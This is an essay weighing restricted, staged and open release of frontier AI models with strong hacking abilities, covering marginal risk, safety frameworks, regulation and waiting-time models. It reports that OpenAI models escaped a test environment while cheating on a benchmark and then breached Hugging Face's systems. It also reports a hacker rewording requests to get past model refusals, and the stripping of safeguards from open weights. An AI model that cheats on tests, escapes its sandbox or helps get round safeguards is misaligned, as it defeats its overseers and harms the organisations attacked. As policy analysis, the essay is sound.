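A company that is ahead of its rivals can delay attackers by keeping its model from them, even if no rival does the same. Attackers then have to wait until another developer catches up or find some other route. If Anthropic's June forecast was right, its restraint could delay the danger by months. The delay can't last longer than the company's lead, though, and a company in third place gains no time for anyone by withholding a model when people can get an equally capable one elsewhere.

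A host can also tighten safeguards or withdraw access if a release goes wrong. That can stop the model from producing more exploits, but it does not undo an attack or delete an exploit that someone has already saved. Defenders also depend on the host's decisions. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that countries can lose access to foreign models they use for cyber defence.

In his November essay, Amodei calls the pressure that careful companies put on their competitors a "Race to the Top". He writes that a company exerts more of this pressure when it is in the lead, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. This complicates the head-start argument, because the leader's progress could spur its rivals on and shorten the lag that restricted release depends on.

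Amodei (2026) makes a related argument about AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He recalls that proposals to pause development in 2023 made little sense to him because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He now thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, could greatly reduce the danger. His essay is about the pace of development rather than access to finished models, but in both cases the value of a delay depends on what people do with the extra time.

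Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for mandatory testing of powerful models by qualified third parties and for government authority to block releases that pose unacceptable risks. Just Security also considers company safeguards only part of the answer, because they work as a strategy only if every model with dangerous abilities has them, including Chinese open-weight models.

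### What the argument depends on

Commey says that anyone who claims restriction gains time should name the groups it affects, list the ways each group could get a substitute, and state what protection defenders can put in place and when. Supporters of the head-start argument would therefore need to show that substitutes take time to appear, that the restrictions hold, and that the chosen defenders act before the time runs out.

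The lag may differ between attackers. An intelligence service might build its own model while a criminal gang waits for one it can download, so the same head start could be long enough to defend against the gang but not the intelligence service.

Restrictions can fail if attackers steal the weights or hijack an account, or if a partner misuses the model. If the model leaks to one skilled group, defenders lose their head start against that group, though other attackers may still have to wait.

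Even a secure head start achieves little if the recipients are slow. Organisations have often taken weeks or months to install new patches, and Just Security argues that they will have to move much faster for Glasswing and OpenAI's programme to succeed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines whether the firms in Glasswing found and fixed more flaws before attackers exploited them.

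Restricted release suits cybersecurity unusually well, because defenders can use the ability to find flaws almost as readily as attackers can. Just Security warns that other risks may need a different response. In biology, early access could help researchers develop a treatment, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it, which takes far longer than shipping a software update. The case for the stricter biology rules at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore rests mainly on keeping dangerous help from people who would misuse it, and much less on giving defenders a head start.

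## The case for open release as wider protection

Opponents of restriction also want defenders to stay ahead of attackers, but they think wide access achieves this better than limiting access to chosen partners. Many of them signed Microsoft's open letter of July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by August 3. The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that many separate teams will find and fix more flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

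Some signatories stand to gain from open weights. For example, NVIDIA sells the chips that run them, and Hugging Face hosts them. But OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, signed too. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The letter defends open weights, while other critics of restriction mainly want many more defenders to have access to hosted models such as Mythos.

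### Attackers with other options

A restriction stops only people who have no other way to get an equally good model. Intelligence services and large criminal groups may build, steal or buy a substitute, while a hospital or a small security firm follows the rules and waits for access. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

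The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, imagines a bank and an attacker that both have the same model. The bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code continuously and repair each flaw permanently. It loses that advantage if only the attacker has such a model.

Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, argues that attackers have always had plenty of flaws to exploit. Long before modern AI, testers hired by his employers to break into their systems succeeded alarmingly often. Defenders have always been short of labour, and he hopes each security engineer might eventually work with a hundred AI agents. He thinks students, junior engineers and hobbyists need the best models to build such systems, much as academics did the early work on fuzzing.

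Saxe also points out that AI has not caused a surge in successful attacks so far. This is weak evidence for releasing stronger models, because developers had restricted the strongest ones, and supporters of restriction would also expect no surge under those conditions.

### More people checking more software

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) divides software security into four stages: detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and spreading the patch. When only the vendor can read a program's code, the vendor has to do all four. Secrecy also protects code less than it used to, because AI is getting better at working out what a program does from its compiled form. Much old firmware exists only in compiled form, and nobody maintains it.

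Open weights also let users adapt a model to work that its developer neglects. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists less common human languages, regional needs and specialised professional tasks as examples. A team that knows a power plant's control software could train a model on it without waiting for an AI company to do so.

Many people already build with open tools. Özcan and colleagues report that the code-sharing platform GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. These figures don't show how many software flaws these people fix. When more people look for flaws, they also file more reports, and maintainers already struggle to check the ones they get. Wider access will protect more software only if the new users also help verify reports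 and write patches.

### Models that nobody can switch off

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events with hosted frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked the real attack commands that staff submitted, because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own machines. With it they did in hours what would usually take days, and none of the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

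NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites the incident as proof that defenders need open frontier models. Hugging Face draws a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable local model ready before an attack and saying the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Trusted access could also help a company that enrols in advance, but perhaps not one that applies during an attack and waits days for a decision.

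The intruders were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). An open model helped to contain the damage that these closed models caused.

A local copy also keeps working if a company or government cuts off the hosted version. The US order of June 12 targeted foreign nationals, but R Street points out that it also shut out defenders in the United States and allied countries.

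Running an open model independently is expensive. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from the newsletter Interconnects, estimates that running a model the size of Mythos would take about a hundred high-end chips and cost around $10,000 a day. A small hospital could not afford that, but it could rent access to an open model from one of several hosts. It would then depend less on any one company, but it would have to send its data outside the hospital.

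### Checking what developers claim

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, outsiders had to take much of the company's account on trust. Anthropic reported that security contractors had agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings. Schneier on Security objects that the company did not say how often the model reported flaws in sound code. Similar models that catch nearly every real flaw also report plausible but nonexistent ones in patched code. Without the false-alarm rate, outsiders can't tell how much expert labour the model still needs.

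Open models let outsiders run some checks themselves. The security firm Aisle gave eight open models the code containing a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and R Street reports that all eight detected it. Anyone can repeat Aisle's test, though finding a flaw in a selected piece of code is easier than finding one in a whole operating system.

Some research, such as the study of how a model works internally, requires the weights. Published weights also remain available after a company stops hosting the model, so other researchers can repeat earlier experiments. Other questions, such as where a model's biases come from, also require the training data.

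Much of this argument supports giving researchers access more than it supports open release. Schneier on Security calls for independent audits, mandatory performance figures and funded access for academics, and says these measures don't require making models like Mythos widely available.

### Marginal risk

Publishing weights also gives them to people who would misuse them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) measure the resulting harm as marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools allow. For example, a model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little risk.

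Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how great the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues judged that six of seven earlier studies of misuse were incomplete by this standard. They found that the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low in early 2024, while the risk from fake sexual images of real people was considerable. For the software finding, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models like Mythos put both assumptions in doubt, at least for defenders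 without access to such models.

The answer also depends on what other developers have released. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI judged the marginal risk of its gpt-oss models to be small, partly because of how they compared with existing open-weight models. On a test of practical biology, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models. But Zhang recounts that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well. If gpt-oss had come out before them, the same weights would have added much more risk.

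GLM-5.3 was a large advance on Z.ai's previous open model, GLM-5.2, but not on Fable 5. It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, it scored 84.5 against 83.8 for Fable 5, though it was weaker than Fable 5 at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 therefore adds little for an attacker who can already get around Fable 5's safeguards, but it may help other attackers a lot.

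Small increases in risk also compound. If ten releases each raised the risk by 5%, together they would raise it by 63%, yet each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. The gpt-oss study therefore recommends considering absolute risk as well. Kapoor and colleagues say that their method does not weigh benefits against harms or cover unforeseen dangers.

### Casual attackers and permanent releases

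Casual attackers often have no other way to get a powerful model, and they have the most to gain from one that supplies the expertise they lack. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies. He gave AI models vague instructions, and the models looked for flaws, wrote exploits and collected data. He was careless enough to edit his résumé on the hijacked server he attacked from.

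This weakens one of Saxe's historical arguments. He recalls that people had similar fears about Metasploit, a free collection of attack tools, and that openness turned out to favour defenders. But tools like Metasploit left more of the work to their users than current models do.

The hacker, however, used hosted models, not open ones. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 flagged only ten violations of their usage policies, and he got past these by rewording his requests. A host can at least close an account once it discovers the abuse.

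The cost of running the largest open models keeps some casual attackers away. The models' safeguards are a weaker barrier, because one skilled person can remove them and publish the modified model for everyone else. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of these "uncensored" versions are already on Hugging Face.

Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has reversed the effects of some of the best methods. Even if a developer leaves the knowledge out of the training data, a user can supply it through a search tool.

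The signatories of the July letter concede that developers can't take back published weights. Delaying release also does harm, because some organisations will suffer attacks that a better model could have prevented, but a developer that waits can still publish the weights at any time.

On July 27, Amodei replied to the letter on behalf of Anthropic. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he agreed that they help competition and give customers more control. But he disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus, while defences would take years. The evidence for openness comes mostly from software, so it provides little basis for conclusions about biology.

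### Staged and verified release

Some proposals keep open weights as an option but delay or limit their release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends judging a model by the risk that would remain after someone had altered it to cause harm. If that risk is broadly acceptable, the developer publishes the weights. If it is tolerable only with precautions, the developer can release the model in stages, host it, or let approved users download it. If the model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release. The limits depend partly on how well society can withstand the harm, so better defences could make a model safe enough to publish later.

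Z.ai had already tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. On August 14 it announced that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks and give selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights on August 28. A Concordia researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

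Two weeks is a short head start, because software makers usually get 90 days to fix a single flaw. Z.ai had also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but people who run the weights themselves can leave them out.

Limiting downloads to verified researchers would allow outside study with fewer copies in circulation, but Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in March 2023, as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce. Researchers could instead examine the weights on machines the developer controls, but they would need the developer's permission.

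Özcan and colleagues say developers should publish weights only if they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Such evidence may be hard to get. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If regulators demanded proof of safety, the strongest models might stay closed indefinitely, but under any lower standard someone would have to decide how much evidence is enough.

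Interconnects estimates that open models lag closed ones by 6 to 18 months, and describes this delay as a natural form of staged release. It calls the delay a good balance between safety and openness, but concedes that an open release might be morally questionable if the model's cyber abilities exceed some threshold. The protection also ends once open models catch up, and GLM-5.3 had overtaken Fable 5 on CyberGym less than three months after Fable 5's release.

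## The case for common rules across developers

Some people want the same release rules for every developer that can reach a dangerous capability, preferably with a public body in charge. They argue that if each developer decides separately, people can get the capability from whichever developer is least careful, however careful most of the others are. Supporters of restricted release and of open release can both leave the decision to the developer, though they disagree about what the developer should do.

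Some developers accept much of this reasoning. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good" and says that some of Google's precautions would protect society only if all relevant organisations took similar ones.

### The most permissive developer

Suppose that ten developers each have a model with the same dangerous capability, and that each has a 10% chance of publishing the weights. Each then has a 90% chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

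1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

One developer can do little about this alone. If it rules out publication, the chance that at least one of the other nine publishes is still 61%. To bring the overall chance down to 10%, each of the ten would have to cut its own chance to about 1%. A single permissive developer could still undo most of the benefit. With nine developers at 1% and one at 50%, the chance of at least one release is 54%.

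Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. If all ten always reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, the chance of any release would be only 10%, and any release would involve all ten. But watching rivals can also make release more likely, because a developer that expects a competitor to publish a similar model next month gains little by waiting.

The chance of a release also depends on how many developers are capable of one. With two instead of ten, the chance is 19%, and with one, release depends on that company's choice. The argument for common rules is therefore weakest just after a breakthrough and grows stronger as other developers catch up. Zhang writes that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones has narrowed considerably. On the biology test that OpenAI used for gpt-oss in 2025, the best models, some open and some closed,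 scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

### Well-meaning developers can still release too much

Even a conscientious developer could have a 10% chance of underestimating a model's harm and releasing it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on personal judgment, the group will act more often than it should, even if all the members care only about the common good.

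Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good. Most developers estimate this correctly and hold back, but the one that most underestimates the harm goes ahead. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them makes a large enough error to publish. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated what the item was worth.

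When a Brown University group published a model similar to GPT-2, it undid the restraint of everyone else who had such a model. The decision was not necessarily wrong, since OpenAI found little misuse.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. A developer that followed it would treat its rivals' restraint as a sign that it might have underestimated the danger. This works without a regulator, but only if every capable developer cooperates, including those that would profit from a release. Amodei warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom.

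A single authority could prevent one optimistic developer from deciding for everyone, but its own mistakes would also apply to everyone. Suppose the authority and each of ten independent developers have a 10% chance of wrongly allowing a harmful release. The chance of release is then 10% under the authority, compared with about 65% if the developers decide separately. If a release would do good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking it, the authority would block it one time in ten, whereas all ten developers would block it only once in ten billion.

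Common rules are most attractive where wrongly releasing a model would do far more harm than wrongly withholding it. One example is a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus. The balance is less clear in cybersecurity, because wrongly withholding a model also leaves defenders exposed to attack.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The largest developers have each published a safety framework that sets out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what precautions they will take. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all make some of their precautions depend on what competitors do, though in different ways.

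In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company considers what it would do if a rival released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI could rigorously confirm this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires. It sets three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must announce that it is making the change.
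- Its safeguards must stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and it must share information to support this claim.

This version dates from April 2025. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it. But OpenAI still used the framework to rate GPT-6 Astra in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1.

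Google considers rivals' models when deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. If similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also judge its protection of a model's weights adequate if it matches or exceeds what other developers give comparable models. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

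According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced this commitment with a less firm one in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or strengthen its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever its rivals do, but it says of the more ambitious recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

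Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic has made no firm promise to wait if it is level with a careless rival, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

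These policies could lower standards one company at a time. Suppose a developer releases a model that writes exploits, with weak safeguards. OpenAI confirms this and relaxes its own safeguards to a level slightly above the other developer's. Google then assesses a comparable model, finds two similar models with light safeguards, and concludes that a third would add little risk. Anthropic no longer has a lead, so its promise to wait does not apply. Each company has followed its published policy, and each may be right that its own decision changed little, but safeguards are now weaker at every company. If the first developer loosens its safeguards again, the minimum OpenAI has set for itself also falls.

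OpenAI's conditions would slow this process. If two companies each promised to stay more protective than the other, they could not take turns weakening their safeguards, so a decline would have to start with a developer that had made no such promise. OpenAI would also have to announce any change, which would give critics a chance to object. But the condition that a change not meaningfully increase overall risk becomes easier to meet as other companies' releases make the world more dangerous.

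Such clauses have a reasonable defence. If attackers can use a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards on a similar one mostly inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic also argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company could no longer do safety research on leading models.

Anthropic wrote in its July policy that this situation had not yet arisen. Since then, OpenAI has slowed the release of Astra for more safety testing, and Anthropic has paused general release of its new models without waiting for rivals to do the same. The clauses allow a race to the bottom, but the two companies' recent conduct is not evidence of one.

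Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties governed all relevant frontier developers. These third parties would decide which developers had to argue that their systems were safe, and whether those arguments were good enough. A company could then keep its safeguards without worrying that a competitor would gain by dropping them. Anthropic also wants countries to agree on similar standards of evidence, so that developers cannot benefit from the most lenient government.

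Such rules could entrench the largest firms. A convincing safety argument takes testers, security engineers and outside reviewers, which Anthropic can afford more easily than a new competitor can. When Amodei called for binding regulation in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

Anthropic proposes to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, partly by letting a developer write one analysis for a broad category of models. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the burden on young companies not working at the frontier. Exemptions help competition, but they leave a dangerous model uncovered if an exempt company builds one. Regulators often decide which models to cover by the amount of computing used in training,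 but Toh and Jain point out that this becomes a poorer guide to capability as training methods improve. They would rely mainly on direct tests of dangerous abilities.

### Who should choose the recipients

Even if every developer were equally careful, someone would have to decide who gets a powerful model first. Anthropic made that choice for Mythos Preview. Its launch partners were all American, and there was a technical reason for selecting them, since people all over the world use the partners' software.

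But deciding who can prepare for attacks is also a political choice. People in a small country might want their own cybersecurity agency to have the model before an American bank does. If two factions both claim to govern a country, a company that gives one of them early access takes sides. No electorate has given a software company the authority to make these decisions, and people who disagree with them have no vote on who runs the company.

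In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a similar objection to letting the industry regulate its own speed. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Karpf thinks people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, even if his concern is sincere.

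Amodei has also asked governments to take some of these decisions away from companies. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests because a bad design can kill many people. He would require tests for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. If a model posed unacceptable risks in these areas, the government could block or reverse its release.

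A government agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private testers. Private testers would compete for business, so a developer might look for the most lenient one. Government inspectors would have to stop that from lowering the standard for everybody.

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic choices well. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot predict a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. For these reasons, he thought in 2023 and 2024 that binding rules might miss the real dangers, and Anthropic instead supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to test for, and gives Mythos Preview as the main example. In November, Amodei outlined broader legislation that would also place outside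 evaluators inside AI companies and limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves.

### Access tiers under public control

Amodei's tests would determine whether a developer may release a model. Toh and Jain propose rules for who may use it. Under their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM), public bodies would assign each AI system to one of three tiers, restricting access more tightly as the potential for harm rises.

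| Tier | Intended use | Who gets access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI for Learning | Education and training | Anyone, including anonymous users | Yes |
| 2: AI for Exploration | Research, development and experiments | Broad at first, with registration and identity checks as capability rises | For some systems |
| 3: Full-Scale Frontier AI | Work with the highest capability and consequences, such as defence or critical infrastructure | Vetted organisations with suitable purposes | No |

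A regulator would rate a system from 1 to 3 on each of four scales: its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the possible consequences in its field (*D*), and its declared use and record of safety (*S*). The highest rating decides the tier:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>).

For example, a company might offer a program for teaching people to code, a use that suggests Tier 1. If tests show that it has Tier 2 capabilities, the regulator places it in Tier 2. If it can also work for long periods with authority over outside systems, its autonomy pushes it towards Tier 3. A developer therefore can't avoid strict controls by describing a powerful model as educational. If the developer can't show that the model's safeguards withstand tampering, the regulator can narrow access or move the model up a tier.

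The regulator would then allow the widest access that kept the expected risk below a chosen limit. Toh and Jain say this maximum level of access should fall as capability, autonomy or possible consequences increase and rise with evidence of safety, but they give no measured values for it. Regulators would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, the question that divides supporters of open and restricted release.

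National AI safety institutes would run the system within their own countries, and an international body would publish common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet. Under a strict reading of Tier 3, Z.ai could not have published the weights of GLM-5.3, and Anthropic could not have offered Fable 5 to any paying customer. The proposal would therefore restrict hosted models as well as open ones. Toh and Jain acknowledge that this would concentrate capability in fewer hands, and they hope to limit that with a broad second tier and special access for researchers, auditors and people who test safeguards.

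Public control also creates opportunities for abuse. A government could block the models of a company that criticises it, or favour its political allies when it chooses who gets early access. Its intelligence services may want to keep a strong model to themselves. These worries apply to the US government's list of trusted partners and to orders like the one of June 12 as much as to any future licensing agency.

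Amodei would limit the power to block releases to the four risks he identifies, and he wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Published criteria and a right to appeal in court would help enforce these limits and give rejected applicants more recourse than they have under Anthropic's current rules. Without such criteria and appeals, a government's decisions would not be much more accountable than a company's.

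National rules also apply only within a country's borders. Toh and Jain expect some developers to publish powerful weights anyway, and claim only that their system would make this rarer and more costly. Even incomplete rules could help. If a rule covered seven of the ten developers in the earlier example and cut each one's chance of publishing from 10% to 1%, the chance of at least one release would fall from 65% to 32%. Nearly all of the remaining risk would come from the three developers outside the rule.

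## How soon others obtain an equivalent model, and who gets it first

Supporters of restricted release expect attackers to wait months for a model as good as the one a developer withholds, while supporters of open release expect skilled attackers to get one sooner than most defenders do. Each side may be right about the attackers it has in mind. Commey's mathematical model accounts for differences between attackers, which helps show what each side would have to prove.

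### Two waiting times

The analytical model has three groups. Skilled attackers can try to get a substitute for a restricted model by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or paying an intermediary. Ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain a small open-source project, mostly lack these options. Casual attackers don't seek one out but will use whatever is cheap and public.

While a developer restricts its model, skilled attackers get an adequate substitute at a random time *T*<sub>S</sub>, and defenders get one at a random time *T*<sub>D</sub>. Each group's weekly chance of getting one stays constant while it waits. The rates λ<sub>S</sub> and λ<sub>D</sub> determine those chances, and the average waits are 1/λ<sub>S</sub> for attackers and 1/λ<sub>D</sub> for defenders.

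Commey assumes that attackers obtain a substitute at a rate λ<sub>S</sub> of 0.95 a year and defenders at a rate λ<sub>D</sub> of 0.70, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. The chance that a group has a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>, which after one year is 61% for attackers and 50% for defenders.

Commey also adds up how long each group can expect to have the capability, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate ρ, the total is

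*A* = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

At Commey's rate of ρ = 0.35, this comes to 2.09 years for attackers and 1.90 for defenders, compared with 2.86 for immediate access. The total rises with λ, the only term in the formula that differs between the groups, so restriction favours skilled attackers over defenders exactly when λ<sub>S</sub> is larger than λ<sub>D</sub>.

That alone does not make release better. Open release gives everyone the model at once, so what it adds for a group at time *t* depends on the chance that the group would still have been waiting:

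Δ*C* = *q* × e<sup>−λt</sup>,

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. If *q* is 1 for everyone, then after one year release adds e<sup>−0.95</sup> = 0.39 of the capability to skilled attackers and e<sup>−0.70</sup> = 0.50 to defenders. But casual attackers, who had almost no prospect of a substitute, gain nearly all of it.

Suppose that casual and skilled attackers each do as much harm with a unit of capability as a defender does good. Release then adds about 1.39 units of harm and 0.50 of protection. If casual attackers do only a tenth as much harm per unit, the harm falls to 0.49, almost equal to the protection. Whether release does more harm than good can therefore depend on how much damage casual attackers do, even when everyone agrees about the skilled ones.

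The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders. After a year, release still adds more to the attackers (0.68) than to the defenders (0.61).

In a simplified version, Commey works out how fast skilled attackers must be before release beats restriction. Imagine that they could never get a substitute, and let θ be the net advantage of restriction in that case, as a share of all the harm they would do if they had the model from the start. The threshold is

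λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

With ρ = 0.35 and θ = 0.5, release is better if attackers would wait less than 2.9 years on average. With θ = 0.9, it is better only if they would wait less than about four months. If casual misuse or permanent losses are so severe that θ reaches 1, release is worse however short the wait.

Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, a defender-first window followed by open release in 31.3%, lasting restriction in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. When Commey allowed the assumptions to vary more widely, the share for lasting restriction rose to 32.3%.

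The comparison is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Over the ranges Commey chose, casual misuse affected the case for restriction more than the speed of skilled attackers did. Restriction's share rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of casual misuse to 38.2% in the highest, and fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of attacker speeds to 12.9% in the fastest.

A developer can also shorten defenders' average wait by approving them for access. A security engineer who passes Anthropic's checks in two days doesn't need a substitute model, and the approval doesn't help attackers who fail the checks. Commey's assumed rates therefore fit release to a short list of partners better than the trusted access that Anthropic and OpenAI now offer.

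### Whether the head start is long enough

A defender-first window gives defenders a real head start only if they finish deploying protection before skilled attackers get a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ</sup>).

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers get a substitute if the window never closed. The second is the chance that defenders finish, attackers get a substitute, or both, while the window is open.

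Suppose defenders take six months on average (μ = 2) and the window is also six months long (τ = 0.5). If λ<sub>S</sub> is 0.95, the head start works about 52% of the time. If λ<sub>S</sub> is 3, meaning attackers wait four months on average for a substitute, it works about 37% of the time. Doubling the window to a year raises that 37% only to 40%, because fast attackers usually have a substitute by then. Doubling the defenders' speed instead raises it to 55%.

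Commey gives a more extreme case, in which defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months. A one-year window then works 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would work only slightly more often.

All these inputs are illustrative. Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured, including how long skilled attackers take to get a substitute, how long defenders take, and how quickly defenders turn access into working protection. The formula also treats deployment as a single event and leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders.

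The model also treats the groups' waiting times as independent, a simplification that matters more for recent events. When a rival developer publishes its weights, attackers and defenders can download them on the same day. Researchers can date these releases precisely, so most of the evidence on waiting times concerns the gap between open and closed models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

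Researchers usually measure the gap in months by taking a new open-weight model and finding the first closed model that performed as well. The gap is the time between the two releases.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was around three months, according to its *Open-weight models*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

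The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a gap about twice as long for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated each model's ability together with the difficulty of each question. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself reported, the model looked level with closed models only two months old.

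CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and two of them were not public, which probably explains part of the difference. Questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on those tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, likewise found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

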